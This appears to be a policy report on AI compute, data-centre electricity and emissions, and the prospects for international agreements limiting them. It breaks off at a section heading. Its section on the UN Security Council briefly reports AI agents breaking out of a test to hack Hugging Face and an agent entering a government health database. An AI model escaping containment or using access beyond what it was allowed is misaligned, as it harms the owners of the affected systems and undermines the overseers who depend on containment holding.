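# Multilateral coordination on AI and the prospects for a climate-aligned agreement on computing power

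## AI's computing power, its electricity use and the agreements that could govern it

Governments discuss AI at the United Nations, the G7, the OECD and a series of international summits, but no binding worldwide agreement covers AI's computing power or the electricity it uses. Some proposals for one come from climate campaigners and some governments, who worry about the fossil fuel that power stations burn to supply data centres. Others come from people worried about dangerous AI systems, because computing power is probably the input to those systems that outsiders can most easily count. A climate-aligned agreement is any international agreement that ties the growth of AI's computing power to climate goals, whether through reporting, clean-power rules or limits.

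### Compute and the buildings that supply it

Compute means the computing power that trains and runs AI. People measure it as either a total number of operations or a stock of chips. The unit for operations is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. AI chips do many of these at once, which suits AI because the work consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a peak rate of about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 FLOP. In practice they would take closer to a month, because chips are idle much of the time while they wait for data from memory or other chips.

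A job of that size would be a training run. Training builds a model. The software makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer, slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers, and repeats this over trillions of words of text. Inference is running the finished model for users. One request needs very little compute compared with a training run, but requests arrive continuously. The same chips can do both jobs, so a count of chips does not show how much of each is being done.

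Data centres draw electricity from the grid or from generators on site. Transformers lower the voltage, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and the chips calculate by using that current to switch billions of transistors on and off. Nearly all of the energy ends up as heat. Fans, chilled water or liquid piped across the chips carry the heat away, which takes more power. Engineers express this overhead as the ratio of the building's total power to the power that reaches the computers, so a ratio of 1.2 means the building uses a fifth more power than its computers do.

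AI has made data centres harder to run. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) describes server racks the size of a large refrigerator that by 2027 could each have the peak electricity demand of 65 households. Each such rack gives off as much heat as 30 domestic gas boilers. The load also swings repeatedly by more than half the rated capacity within a second, and operators are installing batteries to smooth it.

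*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of capacity. That is about 2 kilowatts a chip, the draw of an electric heater. If the site drew 200 megawatts all year, it would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 1.75 billion of the kilowatt-hours on a household bill.

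### How much electricity and how much carbon

Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50%. In April 2026, the agency projected that total consumption would reach 950 TWh in 2030, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling. Its *World Energy Outlook* in November projected a total of 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies.

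Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh that the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* gives for world consumption. Their share should reach around 3% by 2030. *Climate Divide Data Centers*, from the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, puts the 2025 share at 4%, but 485 TWh would be 4% only if world consumption were less than half the IEA's figure. The IEA expects world consumption to rise by about 1,050 TWh a year up to 2027. On its April projection, data centres add about 93 TWh a year, or 9% of that growth.

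These projections are uncertain because efficiency and use are both changing very fast. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given kind of AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would consume under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now. But generating video, or having a model reason at length or carry out a task by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer, and people are doing much more of these things. In the near term, shortages of grid connections, memory chips and gas turbines probably matter more than either trend. Because of these shortages, the IEA thinks the more extreme forecasts for this decade have become less likely, though consumption could follow a higher path after 2030.

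Öko-Institut estimates that the world's data centres emitted at least 170 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2025. The IEA projects that these emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies a similar starting point. Energy use releases roughly 38 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so data centres account for a little under 0.5% of energy-related emissions. Even in 2035, they would produce only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions.

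A United Nations University study projects that data centres will use 935 TWh in 2030, close to the other projections, but that their emissions will be higher, at 399 million tonnes of CO2 (*UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*, 2026). That is about 430 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, whereas the German institute's figures imply 350 grams today. The projections therefore differ more on how dirty the power will be than on how much of it data centres will use. The higher figure looks pessimistic if grids keep getting cleaner, but less so if developers who cannot get a grid connection burn gas on site, as some in the United States have begun to do. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation may be powering data centres by 2030.

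All these totals rest on modelling, since operators publish little about individual buildings. The most detailed attempt to fill the gap is a Harvard study of 403 "hyperscale" data centres in the United States (the largest class, which hosts cloud computing and AI), published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. Its senior author, Dominici (2026), describes the method in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*. No public list of such sites exists, so the researchers compiled one and checked every entry against satellite images. They chose not to use the companies' sustainability reports. They could not observe how hard each building was running, so they estimated its electricity consumption from May 2024 to April 2025 under several assumptions. They then assigned each building a share of CO2 emissions based on the mix of power plants on its regional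 grid, using data from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

The US data centres studied were responsible for an estimated 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 in a year, with a range of 21 to 31 million, which is about what Denmark emits. The previous peer-reviewed estimate, based on 2018 data, was 10.5 million tonnes. The data centres used between 68 and 99 TWh of electricity, around 1.8% of the US total, and fossil fuels generated 54% of the electricity they used. Virginia had 142 of the data centres. A kilowatt-hour used by a data centre in Wyoming caused more than twice the emissions of one used in Oregon, and Dominici concludes that a data centre's location affects its climate impact almost as much as the work it does.

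In WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026), an Associated Press story, several outside experts called the study's conclusions realistic and its use of modelling reasonable, given how little the companies disclose. Denmark is a small emitter, though, and the same 25.7 million tonnes is only about half of one percent of US energy emissions. The researchers also dropped 272 sites for lack of data, according to a newsletter cited in Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026). The study's central estimate of 82 TWh is only a third of the 247 TWh that Öko-Institut gives for all US data centres in 2025, and many more data centres have opened since April 2025. The estimate of 25.7 million tonnes is therefore almost certainly too low for what US data centres emit today.

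Both the Harvard team and the German institute count the power that physically flows through the local grid. Companies often count certificates instead, which they buy to claim the output of a wind or solar farm elsewhere. A company with enough certificates can report almost no emissions from electricity for a building whose grid runs on gas all night. Any agreement about carbon would have to choose between these two methods.

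### Who holds the compute

The United States accounted for about half of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2025 and Europe for 18%, according to Öko-Institut. AI compute is much more concentrated. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had around 75% of high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%. The research group Epoch AI, whose tally of known clusters is the basis for the American figure, put China second in May 2025 with about 15%. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the single site that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly identified large AI cluster in operation. Data-centre electricity use is more evenly spread than AI compute because most data centres do ordinary work such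 as email, video and banking, which companies distribute around the world to be near their customers.

Ownership of AI computing power is even more concentrated. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's total, and much of the rest belongs to a few other American cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. According to the IEA, the capital spending of just five technology companies now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production.

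Where new data centres are built depends mostly on how quickly they can be connected. In the Carnegie paper's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million over its life, while a doubling of electricity prices costs it $441 million. The paper's conclusions are tentative because much of the relevant information is proprietary. If they are roughly right, the distribution of data centres could shift quickly towards any country that can connect sites sooner. The United Arab Emirates already connects them slightly faster than the United States, in about 22 months compared with 24.

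Even fewer firms make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google and Amazon design some for their own use. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of these, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all of the fast memory the chips need, which the IEA expects to remain in short supply until at least the end of 2027. China is building a separate supply chain around Huawei's chips, with less advanced manufacturing.

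### The UN climate process

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the parent treaty of international climate policy. States adopted it in 1992, and nearly every country has joined. It aims to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere below a level that would dangerously disturb the climate. Members must report their emissions, but the treaty sets no numerical cap on any country's emissions. Each country reports the emissions produced on its territory, so when a power station burns gas to supply a data centre, the CO2 appears under electricity generation in the power station's country. The standard reporting tables have no line for data centres.

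The convention's members meet every year at the Conference of the Parties, or COP. They have never adopted a rule for voting on matters of substance, so decisions need consensus, and a few objectors can block wording that most countries want. In an unusual arrangement, Turkey hosted the 31st conference, COP31, in Antalya in November 2026, while Australia presided over the negotiations. Australia's first draft of the main political text had 144 paragraphs, some of which, in the view of Carbon Brief's Simon Evans, "stand no chance of being agreed". The United States was officially absent.

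National climate plans come from the Paris Agreement, a second treaty that the convention's members concluded in 2015. Each member files a plan (officially a "nationally determined contribution") every five years with an emissions target it chooses itself, and each new plan is supposed to go further than the last. Members are legally required to file plans and report on progress, but not to meet their targets. They may include data centres in their plans but don't have to. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, so it no longer has to file a plan.

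The global stocktake is the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of collective progress. It does not assess individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call on states to contribute to tripling renewable power capacity by 2030 and to a transition away from fossil fuels. The next is due in 2028. Each stocktake is meant to inform the following round of national plans, and a statement about data centres in a stocktake could change what a government does only through those plans.

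### Treaties, pledges and supplier regimes

Under international law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it, but its obligations may be light. The Paris Agreement, for example, lets countries choose their own targets. Ratification can take years, and a treaty usually applies to companies only once governments pass laws to carry it out.

A voluntary pledge is a public promise without legal force, so a signatory that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment. Companies can sign as well as governments, and the host of a COP can launch one alongside the negotiations without waiting for consensus. Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, did this with the Antalya AI Pledge on clean power and disclosure for data centres, as WGAU reported.

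In a supplier regime, the states that make a sensitive technology coordinate whom they sell it to. The best-known example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. Its members agree on lists of goods and conditions of sale, and each applies them through its own export licences. The group is not based on a treaty, and buyers have no say in its rules. A supplier regime works only while there are few suppliers and they act together. The supply of AI chips is about as concentrated as that of any product.

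### Carbon, electricity and compute as things to limit

Whatever its legal form, an agreement that sets limits has to specify what it limits. Carbon, electricity and compute are related but not interchangeable, though people often talk as if they were. AI needs large amounts of compute, compute needs electricity, and generating much of that electricity still emits carbon, but the ratio at each step can vary.

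An agreement that capped carbon emissions from data centres would not necessarily limit their computing. An operator could move from Wyoming, which relies on coal, to Oregon, which has more hydropower, and run twice as many of the same chips while emitting less. A cap on electricity use would remove the advantage of moving, because a kilowatt-hour from a dam would count the same as one from a coal plant. But the operator could still increase its computing by switching to chips that do more FLOP per kilowatt-hour. The cap would also apply to banks and video services that have little to do with AI, unless their electricity use could be separated out.

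A limit on compute itself would be measured in operations or chips. It might cap the number of AI chips in a country, or set a compute threshold above which a rule applies, such as a ban on training runs that exceed a certain number of FLOP. An operator could not get around a limit on FLOP by using better chips or building a solar farm. But a cap on training runs would do little for the climate if the same chips were used for inference on a coal-fired grid instead.

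## Why international institutions have not coordinated AI governance

Governments could in principle agree to limit carbon, electricity or compute through any of the international bodies where they discuss AI. Since 2019 they have instead produced several sets of principles, a series of summit declarations, one treaty and a scientific panel. Almost nothing in these measures requires governments to act on the data centres in their territory.

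### What the existing texts require

In May 2019, 42 governments adopted a set of AI principles through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The principles are not legally binding. Governments that adopt them agree to promote AI that is transparent, secure and good for sustainable development, and the OECD tracks their policies. China has not adopted them, though it endorsed principles drawn from the same text at the G20 summit in June 2019.

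In November 2021, the members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI under which governments and companies should assess the carbon footprint and energy use of AI systems over their whole life. UNESCO asks members to report on their progress every few years, but governments face no penalty for failing to make these assessments. The United States was not a member when the recommendation was adopted. It rejoined in 2023 and will leave again at the end of December 2026.

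The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to publish plans for handling severe risks. Britain had hoped for a permanent series of safety summits, but the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that Britain lost control of the subject once other governments began to care about AI for their own reasons. The Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about investment and public benefit. About 60 countries signed its statement, which also covered AI's energy use, but the United States and Britain refused. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 also produced voluntary commitments.

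The only AI treaty is the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed at once. States that ratify it must ensure that their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies and can exempt national security. The convention does not limit the use of computing power or electricity.

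In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts write reports that do not bind governments. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to a UN press release.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva for two days in July 2026, after months of consultations. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a non-binding 18-page summary in September, and governments will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) argues that the Dialogue is legitimate because every country takes part, but that this also makes substantive agreement difficult.

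The Security Council can bind every UN member, but it can impose rules on AI only if neither the United States nor China uses its veto. It held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI on 23 September 2026. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes the background. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI was putting dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within more people's reach. But the meeting was only a briefing, and Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, told the Council that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward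 global governance".

### The Second Committee vote of November 2026

In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, where all 193 members deal with economics and development, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russia introduced the draft, and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. EconoTimes's *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) takes its count from the UN's press release and dates the vote to 25 November. But Kommersant published the result online before midnight on the 24th, New York time, and gives 42 abstentions.

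The 13-point draft would confirm the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI can serve development. It also addresses support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and includes a commitment to human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency, emphasises two other passages, which say that AI should not become the privilege of a few states or companies and call for wider access for developing countries.

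Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Russian media that the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without a few countries and corporations dictating to them. He accused Western governments of using pretexts to put off important decisions. In the committee, Russia said the draft would not duplicate existing processes. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in making AI and writing the rules for it.

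Opponents gave several reasons, but none of those reported by EconoTimes concerned limits on AI. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others. The European Union, represented by Ireland, objected that the draft broke with an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy, where the real discussions had not yet begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said only that the vote showed a lack of consensus. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

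Mexico voted in favour but wanted the Assembly to respect the mandates it had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

The full General Assembly is due to take up the draft in December 2026. The same countries vote there, so it will probably pass. Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so passing it would have little practical effect.

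The split is a change from 2024. In March of that year the Assembly adopted its first AI resolution, led by the United States and co-sponsored by China, and in July it adopted a second, led by China. Both passed by consensus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. By 2026, consensus had also broken down on other subjects. The Second Committee approved 13 texts at the November session and put 12 of them to a recorded vote. The United States voted against one on sand and dust storms because it referred to meetings in Tehran.

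### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China hold about 90% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, so an understanding between the two would matter more than most UN texts. They began 2026 without an official channel on AI. In May, after President Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US government made no such announcement. Asked about guardrails, Trump told Fox News that the two leaders had "talked about it" (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). By July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was preparing to lead an American delegation to talks in September (Quartz, 2026).

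During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). The White House added that both leaders would now use the term "super intelligence" for the technology (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel commits each side to talk to the other when something goes wrong, but not to build fewer data centres or run them on cleaner power. The White House also said after the summit that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028.

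Even some supporters of the talks want them to stay limited. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two countries exchange technical best practice on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating. They would exclude export controls from the discussion. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, after a US-Chinese meeting in Geneva stalled in 2024.

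Finding the right officials may be difficult. In China, at least eight bodies have a stake in AI safety, from the internet regulator to the army, and none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The United States has a similar problem. A June 2026 executive order started a classified process for evaluating models, mainly for cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to run it.

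### Three games with the same result

The lack of a deal has three common explanations. The first is that the leading states want an agreement but can't trust each other to keep it. The second is that they would rather race than accept any agreement. The third is that international institutions may be too fragmented or too weak to produce a deal that states would otherwise make.

Game theory helps to distinguish distrust from a preference for racing. Suppose States A and B each decide whether to hold their stock of AI chips at an agreed level (restrain) or to build as fast as they can (race). State A ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and State B has the same preferences with the roles reversed.

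| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races, B restrains | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A restrains, B races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does (4 rather than 3 if B restrains, and 2 rather than 1 if B races). B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 2, although both would prefer the 3 from joint restraint. A promise to restrain is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it. The remedy is inspection with penalties. If we treat the ranks as amounts, cheating on a partner who restrains gains A one point, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed one. The penalty must therefore be over 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and over 10 if they catch a tenth.

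Repeated dealings can also help, since a state that cheats may lose its partner's cooperation later. This works only if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. A government has no reason to worry about losing future cooperation if it believes the first country to build much stronger AI will stay ahead permanently.

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Here A's best outcome is joint restraint, so it has no reason to cheat and races only if it expects B to race. If we again treat the ranks as amounts, A should show restraint if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. But if showing restraint alone would be a disaster, worth -10 instead of 1, A needs to be about 92% sure of B. States in this position need reassurance more than punishment, and they can get it through hotlines, published figures,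 visits and small steps that each side can see the other take.

Deadlock is different because both states prefer the race. Each gets 3 from it and would get only 2 from joint restraint. A treaty with perfect inspection and heavy fines could hold both states to restraint, but neither would sign it because both would be worse off by their own preferences. An agreement becomes possible only if something changes those preferences, such as a rise in the cost of racing or a concession on another issue, like tariff cuts.

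All three games can end with both states racing, so a race is weak evidence of which game they are in. The two states may not even have the same preferences. If A has deadlock preferences and B has stag hunt preferences, A races whatever B does, and B races in response while truthfully saying that it would stop if A did. The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that anyone who sees conflict should check for deadlock before asking why states failed to act on a shared interest.

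How governments act before any deal exists is more informative. States that want an agreement but fear cheating tend to propose terms and then argue about inspection. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were both willing to discuss a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the talks stalled over on-site inspections. The United States asked for seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. They settled for banning tests everywhere except underground, where a small explosion was hardest to tell from an earthquake without an on-site inspection.

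### Distrust or a preference for racing

There is plenty of distrust between the United States and China, but it hasn't stopped them from talking. Asia Society lists intent, access, verification and relative advantage among the concerns that could upset their talks. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted to talk only because it feared Beijing was getting ahead, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Still, an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts has lasted for years on "mutual interest, not mutual trust", in the words of Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because both governments can see that AI might cause an escalation neither of them intends.

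Compute, though, has not led to a dispute like the 1963 quarrel over inspections. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have offered to cap its own chips or training runs, so neither has had an offer to reject as unverifiable. If fear of cheating were the main obstacle, we would expect at least some bargaining over inspectors by now.

Fear of cheating also poorly explains how the United States has voted at the UN. It voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, which 167 countries supported and five opposed, according to the United Nations. The 2025 resolution only arranged for governments to exchange views. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States explained its vote by saying the resolution might start the world down the path to a global governance regime. Distrust explains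 the American vote against the scientific panel even less well, because the panel can't inspect or punish anyone, and its reports might have been useful to a country worried about what its rivals were building.

These votes show that the United States doesn't want the UN to have authority over AI. It could still want a limit agreed privately with Beijing, so the votes don't prove that it prefers an AI race to any possible deal. The better evidence for deadlock is that the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, has not offered to limit it in any forum, while American companies build data centers as fast as they can get connections to the grid.

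China's preferences are less clear. It supports UN-centred rules for AI, most recently in an October 2026 document titled "Global Governance: Xiong'an Vision" (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). It risks little by doing so while the United States is certain to refuse. China held about 15% of AI compute in 2025. An equal ceiling for both countries, set near China's present level, would require almost no sacrifice from China but would force the United States to switch off most of its chips. A freeze at current levels would let the United States keep its chips but leave China with a fifth of the American total indefinitely. So even if both governments wanted some limit, they might not find one that each preferred to racing. Until China has to respond to a real offer, its enthusiasm for global rules is weak evidence that it would restrain itself.

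Leicht's essay, apparently from 2025, is the fullest argument that no deal is possible. Leicht argues that no major AI power has a real incentive to propose anything the others could accept, and therefore rejects the view that governments face a coordination problem, in which some arrangement would satisfy everyone and negotiators only have to find it. In Leicht's view, the United States needs little from other countries on AI and can regulate at home if it wants to. Countries that depend on American chips won't risk following a Chinese initiative. Middle powers have no leverage, and any limits they propose look like an attempt to catch up.

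This is close to deadlock but not quite the same, because Leicht doesn't claim that the leading states would race even if a deal imposed no burden on them. Part of the argument is that verification has become too burdensome, because inspectors would need access to models and training methods that both governments increasingly treat as state secrets. In the terms of the table, mutual restraint might be worth 3 to a state before inspections but less than 2 once their burden is included, which would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a deadlock. If Leicht is right, less burdensome and less intrusive verification would do more good than the plain deadlock model implies.

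Leicht also expects the rankings to change. The essay opens with the naval arms race after the First World War, which continued for four years at great expense until Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The powers then signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922. Leicht predicts that AI agreements will likewise come late and be narrow, after some event makes the race look too costly to the states winning it.

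The US-Chinese incident channel looks like such an agreement. It is narrow, and the two leaders made it at a summit that also covered tariffs and coal, two months after the Hugging Face attack. The attack does not fully explain the agreement, however, because the leaders had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue.

Leicht's essay also explained the lack of agreement partly by ignorance, which is less convincing now. Leicht pointed out that when the United States sorted the world into three tiers of access to advanced chips, countries in the lower tiers hardly protested, as they surely would have if they had understood what was at stake. Governments now pay much more attention. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier. Mentioning AI in a speech takes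 little effort, but it has become difficult to argue that governments haven't noticed it. Most of them want different things: safety from misuse, a share of the technology, freedom from foreign companies, or a lead over a rival.

The incident channel also shows that two states can be in several games at once. Neither has to give up any chips to use it, and both want to avoid mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, so on incidents they are probably in something like a stag hunt. With a limit on chips, the leader would lose a great deal. Climate benefits are a very weak reason to accept that loss, since data centres account for less than 0.5% of energy-related emissions. Clean-power rules or disclosure requirements would restrict AI much less, so a government that would never agree to limit its compute might still accept them.

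### Withdrawals and weak mandates

Responsibility is also split among institutions. The UN climate process does not count data centres separately. The UN's AI Dialogue covers governance in general but has no power over energy policy. Separate committees of the General Assembly handle disarmament and development. No institution has a clear mandate to deal with the electricity that AI uses, so a government that wanted an agreement on it would first have to persuade others where to hold the talks.

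Mills cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly poorer ones, took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Membership in a universal forum doesn't solve this if a government can't pay for people to represent it, as Zambia's abstention shows.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 international organisations and agreements. They included the UNFCCC, the scientific panel that advises it, and the 24/7 Carbon-Free Energy Compact, a UN-backed pledge to match electricity use with clean power hour by hour, which Google had helped to launch. Leaving the UNFCCC takes a year from formal notice, so the exit can't be complete before January 2027. The United States had already decided to leave the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization, and both exits took effect in January 2026.

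The lack of agreement on AI seems to be mostly a cause of institutional weakness rather than a result of it. The United States left the bodies whose purpose it disagreed with, but stayed in the OECD, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union, where it can promote American technology and contest Chinese influence over standards. The UN system also worked quickly enough when its members were willing. The General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions by consensus in 2024 and had a panel of scientists in place less than six months after deciding to create one. The UN's structure also doesn't prevent the United States and China from limiting compute between themselves.

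Once the United States leaves the climate process, it no longer has to send reports, so other countries know less about the largest group of data centres in the world. Its diplomats also lose contact with the subject, and a later administration that wanted to return would have to rebuild that expertise. However, COP decisions need consensus, and a country that has left can't block them. The remaining members may therefore find it easier to agree on wording about data centres, though that wording would cover much less of the world's AI.

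### One institution or many

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 to describe the rules on plant genetic resources, where trade, farming and conservation bodies had each claimed part of the subject. Robert Keohane and Victor applied it to climate change in 2011, arguing that a loose collection of institutions could adapt better than one comprehensive regime, especially when states' interests differ and nobody is sure which policies will work.

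The drawback is that a government that expects to lose in one forum can take the issue to another or found a new one. The European Union made a similar complaint when it said the Russian draft would influence a separate UN process in advance. China also has its own alternatives. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times.

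*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and security institutions to compare a single international organisation with several separate ones. A central body would have more political weight, and small countries could follow one set of meetings instead of a dozen. But central bodies tend to be slow. Countries finished the first round of postwar trade talks within a year in 1947, while the round that began in 1986 took more than seven years. Rules that every country will accept are also usually weak. Whether a central body would stop governments from choosing the forum that suits them best depends on how it is designed.

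They concluded that a well-designed organisation for a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate bodies learned to organise themselves. Six years later, there is little sign that the bodies have done so. The Russian draft supported a panel and a Dialogue that the Assembly already had, and Mexico, which voted for the draft, asked the Assembly to respect the existing mandates of both.

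Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and colleagues (2024) make a more definite recommendation in *Global AI Governance*, which is to strengthen the present regime complex by giving existing institutions more capacity and coordinating them better. Progress in one area could then encourage progress in others, and the system would remain flexible enough for a technology that changes every few months. They were responding to proposals for ambitious new bodies, such as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which they thought unrealistic because AI is too central to competition between states, existing institutions already work badly, and governments disagree about which problems come first.

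This is sensible advice for the problems that better institutions can solve. The OECD and the International Telecommunication Union could agree on a common way to count the electricity that AI uses, and a fund could pay for poorer countries' delegations. Such work also provides the figures and contacts that states in a stag hunt need before they can trust each other. But it does not change the leading states' incentives. Roberts and colleagues wrote before the United States, the main holder of compute, voted against the scientific panel and ordered its own exit from the UNFCCC. The regime complex can still be useful to other countries while the United States partly leaves it, but better coordination among its members is unlikely to bring the United States back.

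The record best supports a version of the deadlock explanation, at least for limits on compute and on the American side. Distrust is real, but there has not yet been an offer for it to block. It would become the main obstacle as soon as both governments wanted a limit. That may happen soon if AI systems keep breaking into other people's computers and more industry leaders call for a slower pace. Weak institutions make agreement harder for the countries that do want one.

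Those countries could go ahead without the United States. An agreement that included every data centre outside the United States would cover about half of global data-centre electricity use but only about a quarter of AI compute.

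## The case for disclosure and voluntary pledges within the UN climate process

At a minimum, a group of countries could publish figures on AI's energy use and emissions without the United States. Supporters of this approach want governments and companies to measure both before anyone negotiates limits. They would work through the annual climate conferences and existing standards bodies, and keep each step easy enough for almost every country to accept. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has done much of the organising.

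### Why start with measurement

One argument for disclosure is that nobody yet knows enough about data centres' electricity use to set a sensible limit. Estimates of American consumption run from 82 TWh a year for about 400 of the largest sites to 247 TWh for all data centres. An annual cap of 150 TWh would change nothing if the true total were 82 TWh, but would force operators to switch off nearly 40% of their load if it were 247 TWh.

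Using existing institutions also saves time. Members of the UN climate convention already meet every year and file emissions reports, so adding data centres to those reports would take much less work than negotiating and ratifying a new treaty.

The main argument for including every country is that companies could otherwise relocate to avoid disclosure. *People, Planet, Progress*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, warns that if only a few countries require disclosure, companies might move to places with looser rules. A light requirement that applied everywhere would remove that option.

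Disclosure would not require a government to give up any chips, but it could reveal sensitive information. OpenAI's site in Abilene has about 2 kilowatts of capacity for each chip, so anyone who learns the power draw of a similar building can estimate how many chips it holds. Companies may not want competitors to have that number, and security officials may not want rival governments to have it. National totals reveal much less than figures for single sites, but they are less useful for checking what any company does.

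### From Baku to Antalya

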